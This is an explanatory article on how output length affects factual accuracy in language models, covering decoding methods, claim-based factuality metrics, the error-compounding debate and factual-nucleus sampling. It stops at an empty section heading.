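# Output length and factual accuracy in language models, and whether writing in short steps helps

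## How a language model writes, and how factual accuracy is counted

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. An answer can run to thousands of tokens, and long answers tend to contain more false statements than short ones. Researchers have proposed several causes: small errors may compound as the text grows, the random selection of many of the tokens may introduce mistakes, or the model may run out of facts it can state reliably about its subject. These causes call for different remedies, one of which is to have the model write in short steps, with or without a check between them. Telling the causes apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces text and how researchers count its errors.

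### One token at a time

A language model takes a stretch of text, its context, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, a vocabulary of only four words. The network first gives each word a score, called a logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A separate rule picks one word, and the program appends it to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. This process, called autoregressive generation, repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

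The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given everything before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In the example, "all" has probability 0.44, and Jurafsky and Martin give "the" a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in the context. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Since no factor exceeds 1, the product can only shrink as the text grows, whether the text is true or false. A correct sentence of thirty words may have a tiny probability because there are many other ways to say the same thing, so a shrinking product of token probabilities does not by itself show that accuracy is falling.

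The context affects accuracy. During training, the model predicts each token from the actual text before it, which is called teacher forcing. During generation, the context also includes the model's own earlier output, along with any mistakes in it, and plain autoregressive generation has no step that goes back to correct them.

### Picking the token

The decoding method is the rule for picking a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all", so the same model and context produce the same text every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time.

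Temperature is a setting that changes the distribution before a token is drawn. The program divides every logit by the temperature, then applies softmax as before. Values below 1 widen the gaps between the scores and favour the top word, while values above 1 flatten the distribution. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, removes the unlikely words. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defined the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The program discards the other tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.75, the nucleus is "all" and "the", since 0.44 + 0.33 = 0.77, and dividing each probability by 0.77 gives 0.57 and 0.43. The temperature rows below are Jurafsky and Martin's figures, and the nucleus rows follow from the definition.

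| Setting | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 1 (plain sampling) | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Temperature 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |

The cut matters more in a real vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of tokens, than in the four-word example. Holtzman and colleagues traced the incoherence of plainly sampled text to the long tail of tokens that are individually improbable but together come up often. In their tests with GPT-2, a 2019 model, searching for the most probable text instead produced bland prose that fell into loops. The size of the nucleus varies, from many tokens where many would fit to one or two where the next word is nearly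 certain.

None of these settings consults any facts. If a false date is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding writes the false date.

### Splitting a text into claims

A long answer is rarely all true or all false, and even a sentence is too large a unit to mark. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. They split each text into atomic facts, or claims, which are short statements that each convey one piece of information. A ChatGPT biography of about 155 words yielded about 35 claims.

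If a text contains T claims and a reference source supports S of them, its factual precision is P = S/T. Each claim has equal weight. A model's FActScore is the average of P over the prompts it answers. The average excludes refusals, so ChatGPT's score of 58% leaves out the 14% of prompts on which it declined to write a biography. Min and colleagues judged support against a source that readers trust, in their case Wikipedia, and did not try to settle what is true in general.

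Human labelling for FActScore cost about $4 per biography, so most later work relies on automatic evaluators. Three of these are relevant to output length. The automated version of FActScore has a language model split the text into claims, then checks each claim against the subject's Wikipedia page. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead. It rewrites each claim to stand alone (replacing "the film" with the film's title, for example), drops claims irrelevant to the prompt, and by default runs five searches for each remaining claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third, BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), for an experiment on length. BAFE checks a Wikipedia page first, then runs one Google search for each claim the page doesn't support. A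 claim counts as an error if neither source supports it.

Zhao and colleagues compared the three on 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators, who could use the internet freely, labelled every claim, and the study treated the majority label as correct.

| Evaluator | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
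| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore came last mainly because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page, which can omit true facts. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty included the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which Flaherty's page does not mention. Min and colleagues had reported an error below 2% for their automated method, but they were comparing its overall score with the score from annotators who also worked from Wikipedia, so the two results are compatible. The comparison in the table comes from BAFE's developers and covers only biographies, and even BAFE's verdicts differed from the annotators' on 84 of the 786 claims.

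Such mistakes could distort a comparison between short and long texts if they are more common in one than in the other, and there is some reason to worry that they are. An evaluator labels a true claim "unsupported" whenever its search finds no evidence. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people audit 300 verdicts from VeriScore, a search-based successor to SAFE. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Precision also fell by about twenty points when Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. If few web pages contain the details that a model adds late in a long text, missing sources could account for part of any measured decline in accuracy with length.

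How a response is split into claims also affects its score. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and split one sentence about the Longwood House museum into four overlapping claims. Trivially true claims raise both the count and the precision. VeriScore therefore keeps only claims that describe a specific event or state and that a search could plausibly confirm or refute, and ignores advice, opinion and fiction. Even so, when Amatya and colleagues ran the extraction twice on the same response, they got identical claim lists less than half the time.

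### Recall, and the score F1@K

Precision favors short answers, since a model can score 100% by writing one safe sentence about a person. Evaluators therefore use a second measure, factual recall, which is how much of the information a reader would want appears in the answer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) defines it as coverage of a reference set, a list of relevant facts that the evaluator draws from documents about the topic. Such lists take work to build, and *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes that most research on long answers has measured only precision.

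SAFE came with a cheaper substitute, which Song and colleagues took over for VeriScore. The researcher fixes a number K of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. Recall is then R = min(1, S/K), and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 64, a text with 10 claims, all supported, has P = 1 and R = 10/64 = 0.16, so its F1@64 is 0.27. A text with 80 claims, 68 of them supported, has P = 0.85 and R = 1, so its F1@64 is 0.92. The longer text scores much higher even though it contains 12 unsupported claims and the shorter one contains none. Measured results show the same effect. In *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

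The weak point of F1@K is the constant K, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they tested, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the pool. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls the constant "semi-arbitrary" and reports the plain number of supported claims instead. Both measures count a true claim whether or not it answers the prompt. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, for every method that wrote at length, around two fifths of the biographies contained true but irrelevant filler. F1@K may therefore rise with length because the text covers the subject better, or only because it is padded.

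### Three ways to be less accurate with length

"Longer texts are less accurate" can mean that they contain more false claims in total, that they are less likely to be free of error, or that each claim in them is more likely to be false. Factual precision falls only in the third case.

Suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of being false, wherever it appears in the text, and that errors are independent. A text of T claims then contains 0.05 × T false claims on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.95^T.

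| Claims in the text | Expected precision | Expected false claims | Chance of no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 20 | 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 60 | 95% | 3 | 5% |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |

With a 5% chance of error in each claim, the 60-claim text is almost certain to contain a mistake, yet its last claim is exactly as reliable as its first. The argument that small errors compound with length relies on the same multiplication of each claim's chance of being correct. That product shrinks as the text gets longer, but the expected share of correct claims, or precision, stays at 95%. Splitting the text into six pieces of ten claims would change neither result unless it lowered the error rate per claim. Each piece would have a 60% chance of being error-free, and all six together would still have a 5% chance.

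Unlike the other columns, the last one also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose one text in twenty is false throughout and the rest have no errors. Precision is still 95% at every position, but 95% of the 60-claim texts are free of error. If every text instead had exactly three false claims, scattered at random, precision would be the same but no text would be free of error. The chance of an error-free text therefore has to be measured separately.

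Developers do sometimes publish both quantities. OpenAI, in *Introducing GPT-5.4*, reported in March 2026 that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, while its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The prompts were ones on which users had flagged factual mistakes. A gap of that size is what the arithmetic would lead one to expect. If the error rate per claim fell by a third, from 6% to 4%, in answers of 25 claims with independent errors, the share of answers containing at least one error would fall from 79% to 64%, a drop of about 19%. (The 6%, the 4% and the 25 are invented for the illustration.)

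A single accuracy score for texts of one length cannot show whether claims become less reliable as a text goes on. If the first twenty claims of a text are right 98% of the time, the next twenty 95% and the last twenty 92%, overall precision is 95% and the expected number of false claims is three, the same as for a text of sixty claims with a constant 5% error rate. With independent errors, the chance that the text contains no false claims is 4.5%, against 4.6% at the constant rate. To detect a decline, an experimenter has to score claims by their position or compare precision across texts of different lengths.

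## The argument that small errors compound with length

The best-known argument that long answers must fail comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) said that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the fault is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He gave his reason on one slide, and most of the later debate concerns its assumptions.

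### LeCun's formula

LeCun pictured all possible token sequences as a tree that branches at every token, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. The smaller tree has many branches too, since a correct answer can take many wordings. A model writing an answer follows one path outward from the root, and *e* is the probability that the next token takes it out of the smaller tree. Suppose that *e* is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that a path never returns once it has left. An answer of n tokens then has to survive n separate chances of going wrong:

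P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With *e* = 1%, a 100-token answer is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Better training can lower *e*, but for any fixed value above zero, the probability still approaches zero as the answer grows.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Length at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 | 69 |
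| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 |

The Harvard slide gives the formula without its assumptions. A slide from a later seminar adds "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun also called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman responded by asking whether a model might correct itself. Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* and disputes only whether real systems meet its three conditions: a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery.

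By the chain rule, a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts, including one that contains only true texts, so writing one token at a time does not make errors inevitable. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the most tempting defence of such models, but point out that it shows only what a perfect predictor could do. LeCun's argument is about imperfect ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider it limited too, because it describes a failure while the model is generating text. The model may still have learned to predict each next token very well, in which case a separate program that checks the text and backtracks after an error could get a correct answer out of it.

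### How accuracy per step sets the length

The same algebra can be turned around to give the length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon. Let p be the probability that one step succeeds, where a step may be a token, a claim or an action, and let s be the chosen success rate. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

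H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, the horizon H is about 69 steps at a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. This improvement multiplies the manageable task length by ten, but on a test made of single steps it adds less than one percentage point and could look like stagnation. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Going from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25% doubles it each time, even though the second step adds less accuracy than the first. The effect almost disappears at low accuracy, where raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the horizon from 1 step to 1.4.

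The conclusions that LeCun and Sinha and colleagues drew from this algebra, his pessimistic and theirs optimistic, both depend on p, the accuracy per step, staying constant. Sinha and colleagues assumed this only for the derivation. In their experiments, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because mistakes already in the context made new ones more likely.

### Drifting away from the training data

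LeCun's formula gives the chance that an answer contains no error, while an older argument from research on imitation learning concerns the number of errors. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, tried it on a racing game and on Mario Bros. An expert driver rarely strays to the edge of the track, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back from there. A learner that steers slightly wrong can therefore reach a position its training did not cover, where it is likely to steer worse than before.

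Let ε be the probability of a mistake at one step, measured in situations that the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps. If a mistake has no effect on later steps, the learner makes εT mistakes on average. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The chance that the learner has made a mistake by step t is at most εt, so the expected number of mistakes over all T steps is at most about εT²/2. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) gives a bound of the same order, T²ε. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, that bound allows up to 10 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes don't affect later steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) caps the bound at T, because a learner can't make more than T mistakes in T steps.

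Language models face a similar mismatch, called exposure bias, because teacher forcing trains them on text that people wrote, but during generation they continue their own. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that teacher forcing is mathematically a form of imitation learning, where the writers of the training text are the expert and each token is an action. The same bounds therefore apply, and the accumulated error over T tokens lies between εT and εT². At the upper bound, the average error rate per token rises in proportion to length. That would lower factual precision, whereas a constant *e* would leave it unchanged.

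Arora and colleagues looked for this growth in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. They gave it 20,000 openings of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles and let it continue each to at most 512 tokens. They measured error as the distance between the model's next-token probabilities and those of a second GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which served as the expert. Accumulated error grew almost quadratically, but with error defined this way, the result is little direct evidence about false claims. Three years earlier, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) had found some loss of quality when models continued their own text, but the loss did not increase as that text got longer. The models tended to recover from a distorted context.

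Later theory also weakens the case for quadratic growth. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reanalysed imitation learning with the logarithmic loss used to train language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. If one network serves every step and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, their bound on total mistakes grows only linearly with length, so the error rate per step need not rise. The proof assumes the network can represent the expert exactly. Human writers also don't always choose the same word in the same place, and Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary their choices, quadratic growth can still occur unless bad actions are easy to recover from. In their small experiments on language generation, length made little difference to performance. Quadratic growth is thus a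 worst case, and whether a model reaches it depends largely on how well it recovers from mistakes.

### A few risky tokens

LeCun's formula gives every token the same risk. In the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", the tokens that carry the city and the year can easily be false, while "was" and "in" can hardly go wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore split the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and n − k others that grammar and nearby words largely settle:

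P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

By one estimate, key tokens make up 5% to 10% of a text. If every token in a 1,000-token text has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole text is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If only 50 key tokens carry that risk and the rest are safe, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

That is a large difference, but the decay is still exponential if key tokens stay at 5% of the text however long it gets. The chance of a correct text is then 0.99 raised to the power 0.05n, which decays twenty times more slowly and reaches one half at about 1,380 tokens instead of 69. Arbuzov and colleagues need the further hypothesis that k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than n to avoid exponential decay. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the chance of a correct text falls only as a power of n. If k stops growing because the text has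 already established every fact it depends on, the chance levels off.

The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their framework as "a synthesis, not a derivation", and nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their most direct estimate of k comes from a study that looked for tokens that depend on distant parts of the context. That study may miss tokens such as Curie's birth year, which a model has to supply from memory whether the context is long or short.

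Factual prose is also a hard case for the hypothesis. A biography twice as long as those Min and colleagues split into claims would normally contain many more names, dates and places. A long list of facts needs new key tokens throughout, whereas a long argument about a few agreed facts might need few per page. In a follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) concede that reliability remains hard where the number of hard decisions grows with the task. They also reviewed published results that show steep declines and found that accuracy fell mainly with features of the task, such as the number of facts involved, and less with token count.

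The risk of error can even be concentrated in a single token. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write out the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first move is difficult, because each later point has one onward connection. During training the model sees the earlier part of the correct path, so it can learn to follow connections without learning to choose the right path. If it then guesses among five paths, it will be right one time in five, whether the paths have five points or fifty. Its failures come from not having learned the first choice rather than from small errors accumulating.

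### Recovering from a mistake

In 2023 the essayist Gwern Branwen, whom Arbuzov and colleagues cite, objected to the no-recovery condition. He pointed out that models which reason in writing often revise what they have written, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise as a text gets longer. A model might write that 17 × 24 = 398, check by adding 340 and 68, and conclude with 408. The final answer is right despite the earlier mistake, but it would have been wrong if the model had stopped before checking.

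Miranda proposes a simple model in which, at each step, a text that is on track goes off track with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. As texts get longer, the share on track approaches r/(e + r). With invented rates of e = 1% and r = 10%, that share is about 91%, compared with zero if texts never recovered. Miranda suggests testing this model against LeCun's on systems that have a program to check their steps, but his post reports no measurements.

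How much self-correction weakens LeCun's argument depends on what counts as an error. His *e* counts only tokens that take an answer permanently outside the set of correct answers. If an answer with a corrected slip still counts as correct, the formula holds with a much smaller *e*. For example, if a model slips on 1% of tokens but later corrects 99 of every 100 slips, *e* is 0.01%, and the chance of a correct answer falls to one half at 6,931 tokens instead of 69. An ordinary error rate includes the slips that are later corrected, so it can't be used as *e*, which makes the formula hard to use for predictions.

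Corrections help most when only the final answer matters. If a model gives the wrong birthplace in a biography and corrects it two sentences later, the error is still on the page and may already have misled the reader. Models that write hidden reasoning before they answer can correct such mistakes before the reader sees any text.

### Long repetitive tasks

The formula implies that if the error rate per step is constant, the logarithm of the success rate should fall in a straight line as the task gets longer. This is easy to test on tasks with one exact answer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested it on five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without external tools. The models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum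 mechanics. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right, and the study used about 100 problems for most lengths.

The straight line failed for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short problems and then dropped faster than a constant error rate allows. Hou and colleagues described the curves with an accumulation factor α:

P(all N steps correct) = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

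Here β₀ is the error rate for very short problems, and α = 1 gives ordinary exponential decay. The fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. Even an α slightly above 1 matters, because the exponent grows with N. The table shows the effect for β₀ = 0.1%, a value chosen for illustration.

| Steps | α = 1 | α = 1.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 97% |
| 50 | 95% | 81% |
| 100 | 90% | 15% |

Three other curves with a plateau and a drop fitted the data about as well as this equation, and one of them did best on 14 of the 19 combinations. For each combination, all four curves gave nearly the same length at which accuracy reaches 50%. That length ranged from 7 to 344 steps across the combinations.

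The result rejects the combination of independent errors and a constant error rate. Hou and colleagues present it as a rejection of independence alone, but independent errors that become more frequent in longer problems would bend the curve in the same way. The curve also does not show that early mistakes cause later ones. It shows the chance of a flawless answer, and an answer stops being flawless at its first mistake, which no earlier mistake in that answer could have caused. Mistakes in the model's hidden reasoning, or in the other nine problems in the same reply, could still contribute. Hou and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

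One candidate mechanism needs no earlier mistake. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the simple formula fits poorly, in tests of three models on eight repetitive tasks with 200,000 prompts. They attribute the errors to attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In their account, slight inaccuracies in attention add up over a long sequence of similar tokens until the total crosses a threshold and the model picks a wrong token. Their equation has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2 it reduces to

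accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that gave the same 63% at length 100 would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. The equation matched most of the measured curves well, deviated systematically on some and failed completely on one task.

If mistakes do raise the risk of further mistakes, the number of errors can grow quickly. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates this by assuming that each step has a basic error rate, plus a fraction c of the summed error rates of all earlier steps. The error rate then grows by a factor of 1 + c at every step. Starting from 0.1% with c = 3%, it reaches 1.9% at step 100. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not estimate c from data.

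These tests show that accuracy per step can get worse with length even when every step is equally easy. This may not apply to factual prose, because each new sentence requires different knowledge and the model doesn't have to keep its place among hundreds of near-identical symbols.

### When a mistake is final

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, reaches LeCun's conclusion without assuming that errors are independent. He defines sequence fidelity as the probability that an output stays within a set distance, or tolerance, of a reference answer. The measure of distance depends on the task, such as the number of failed tests for a computer program or the difference in meaning for prose. His bound rests on two main assumptions. One is that extending two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens never undo an error. The other is that, as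 long as the output is still within the tolerance, each new token has a probability of at least ε of exceeding it by itself. The output then stays within the tolerance at each step with probability at most 1 − ε, and fidelity after L tokens is at most e^(−εL), where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. With ε = 1%, this bound is 37% at 100 tokens, as in LeCun's example. Small deviations can lower fidelity further, because they use up part of the tolerance.

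In this version, the error rate may vary from token to token but must stay at or above ε. But the two assumptions are close to the points in dispute. The first excludes the self-correction that Gwern described, and the second excludes a text in which most tokens carry almost no risk. Majumdar does allow for an outside checker that replaces faulty text before the model continues, and shows that this can only reduce the accumulated drift.

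He also argues that output should degrade more slowly with length for computer code than for poetry, because a token of code depends mostly on nearby tokens, while a poem has to cohere as a whole. His bounds do not establish this. They set a maximum rate of additional decline for code and a minimum rate for poetry, but both bounds are exponential in length, and the result does not determine which rate is larger.

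Whether LeCun's formula applies therefore depends on the task and on how the result is judged. When a model writes out a 200-digit sum in one pass, a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong, and nothing later corrects it. LeCun's reasoning fits that case, although Hou and colleagues' evidence suggests that a constant error rate estimated from short sums would be too low for long ones. When only the last line of a worked solution counts, a longer text gives the model more opportunities to find its mistakes. Mistakes in a biography usually remain, so the chance that the text has no errors shrinks as claims are added. The formula cannot show whether factual precision also falls, because it assumes a constant error rate.

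## What random sampling adds to factual error

LeCun's formula takes the error rate per token as given. Part of that rate can come from random sampling, which sometimes selects a false name or date even when the model assigns the true one the highest probability.

### From an uncertain token to a false statement

Suppose a model has written "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in" and, counting a year as one token, gives 1867 a probability of 0.85 and 1868 a probability of 0.15. Greedy decoding always picks 1867, the correct year. Plain sampling picks 1868 about 15% of the time, and the sentence reads just as smoothly. The wrong year then becomes part of the context for everything that follows. If the model next calculates Curie's age when she shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics from that year, it will get 35 instead of 36.

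A biography requires many such draws. The table assumes 20 of them, all independent and with the same two probabilities.

| Setting | Chance of error per fact | Expected errors in 20 facts | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3% | 0.6 | 54% |
| Plain sampling | 15% | 3 | 4% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 15% | 3 | 4% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

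Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 does not rule out the error here. The correct year, 1867, has a probability of only 0.85, so the false year, 1868, stays in the nucleus. If the model had given 1867 a probability of 0.95, the same setting would have removed 1868.

Sampling by itself lowers factual precision by the same amount throughout a text, as any constant error rate would. Precision falls as the text goes on only if something else changes, such as the model being less certain about the facts it states later.

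Greedy decoding looks perfect in the table only because the true year was the more probable one. If the model had the two years the wrong way round, greedy decoding would be wrong every time and sampling would be right in 15 texts out of 100. To compare the methods fairly, suppose that the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 75% are true 75% of the time. Greedy decoding is then right with the probability of the top candidate. Sampling draws candidate i with probability pᵢ, and that candidate is true with probability pᵢ, so

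P(sampled answer is true) = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

This sum is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For a calibrated model, sampling is therefore never more accurate on average than greedy decoding, though the drop in accuracy varies a lot.

| Candidate answers | Greedy is right | Sampling is right |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.99, one at 0.01 | 99% | 98% |
| One at 0.75, one at 0.25 | 75% | 62.5% |
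| One at 0.5, fifty at 0.01 | 50% | 25.5% |
| Ten at 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

Random sampling adds few factual errors when the model is nearly certain, and none when it has no idea which candidate is right. Most of the errors it adds are in facts that the model half knows.

### Greedy decoding against nucleus sampling

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured this loss in five models with between 126 million and 530 billion parameters. The models had learned only to predict text and had no further training to follow instructions. Each received an opening sentence, such as one about the symptoms of lung cancer, and continued it. Lee and colleagues then compared the continuation with Wikipedia. Named-entity error is the share of names and similar items in the text that do not appear in the relevant article. The entailment ratio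 is the share of texts that a separate model judged to follow from a matching Wikipedia sentence. For the largest model, given true opening sentences, the results were:

| Measure | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Named-entity error | 33.3% | 20.85% |
| Entailment ratio | 11.8% | 31.94% |
| Repetition at the end of the text | 0.13% | 15.88% |

Greedy decoding lowered named-entity error by 12 to 15 percentage points at every model size. The 8.3-billion-parameter model had a lower error rate with greedy decoding (28.06%) than the 530-billion-parameter model had with nucleus sampling.

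Greedy decoding lowered error but made the text more repetitive. After the sentence about lung cancer, the largest model wrote an American Cancer Society estimate of new cases, then repeated it until it reached the length limit. Holtzman and colleagues had found the same kind of loop in GPT-2. The repetition may explain part of the lower error, because a text that repeats itself states fewer new facts.

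Another weakness of the error figures, shared with FActScore, is that a true name counts as an error if the article omits it. This raises the error figure for sampled texts if they stray further from the article's subject. On 200 texts, named-entity error had a correlation of −0.77 with the judgements of one expert, who was also an author of the paper, but only −0.46 with the majority vote of that expert and two paid annotators. The gap between the two decoding methods is large enough to be credible, but 33.3% is not the share of claims that are false.

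### Less randomness towards the end of a sentence

Lee and colleagues suspected that random sampling harms factual accuracy more late in a sentence than early in it. Many continuations are possible at the start of a sentence, but by the end, the earlier words have narrowed the subject so far that few continuations are true. In their example, the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", nothing is false until after the word "is".

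Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the nucleus as each sentence proceeds. For the t-th token of a sentence, it uses

pₜ = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

where p is the starting value, λ is a decay factor below 1 and ω is a floor. The program repeats these steps:

1. At the start of a sentence, it sets the nucleus to p and draws the first token as usual.
2. Before each further token, it multiplies the current value by λ, so that fewer unlikely tokens remain available.
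3. If the result falls below ω, it uses ω instead, which keeps some variety.
4. After a full stop, it returns to p.

With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the nucleus threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth. From the twelfth token on, it stays at 0.3. The method then picks the most probable token, as greedy decoding does, unless the probability is spread so widely that no token reaches 0.3.

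Lee and colleagues added the parts one at a time to the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Diversity in the table is the number of distinct four-word sequences across ten texts for the same prompt, adjusted for length.

| Method | Named-entity error | Repetition | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Decay only (λ = 0.9) | 41.1% | 30.7% | 0.43 |
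| Decay and reset | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 1.2% | 0.78 |

The reset accounted for most of the drop in repetition, cutting it by two thirds while adding less than half a point of error. With the floor at 0.3, the full method kept most of greedy decoding's accuracy and had less than a quarter of its repetition. Lee and colleagues also found that, at equal levels of repetition or diversity, it made fewer errors than ordinary nucleus sampling with a lower p.

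That comparison supports the hypothesis about late tokens only indirectly, because it scores whole texts rather than errors by their position in the sentence. The rule also relies on facts coming late in the sentence, as they often do in English. Suppose the model gives 1867 a probability of 0.75 and 1868 the rest. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", the year is the eighth word, and if each word is one token, the nucleus has shrunk to 0.43 and excludes 1868. In a sentence that opens with "In 1867", the year is the second word, so the nucleus is still 0.81 and the model can pick 1868.

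The best result, a named-entity error of 14.5% for the 530-billion-parameter model, required both further training and a new decoding rule. Lee and colleagues trained the model further on Wikipedia, putting the article's title before each sentence and concentrating the training on the second half of the sentence. This reduced the error from 33.3% to 18.3% under ordinary nucleus sampling. Switching to factual-nucleus sampling reduced it by another 3.8 points.

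### Errors that remain without a random draw

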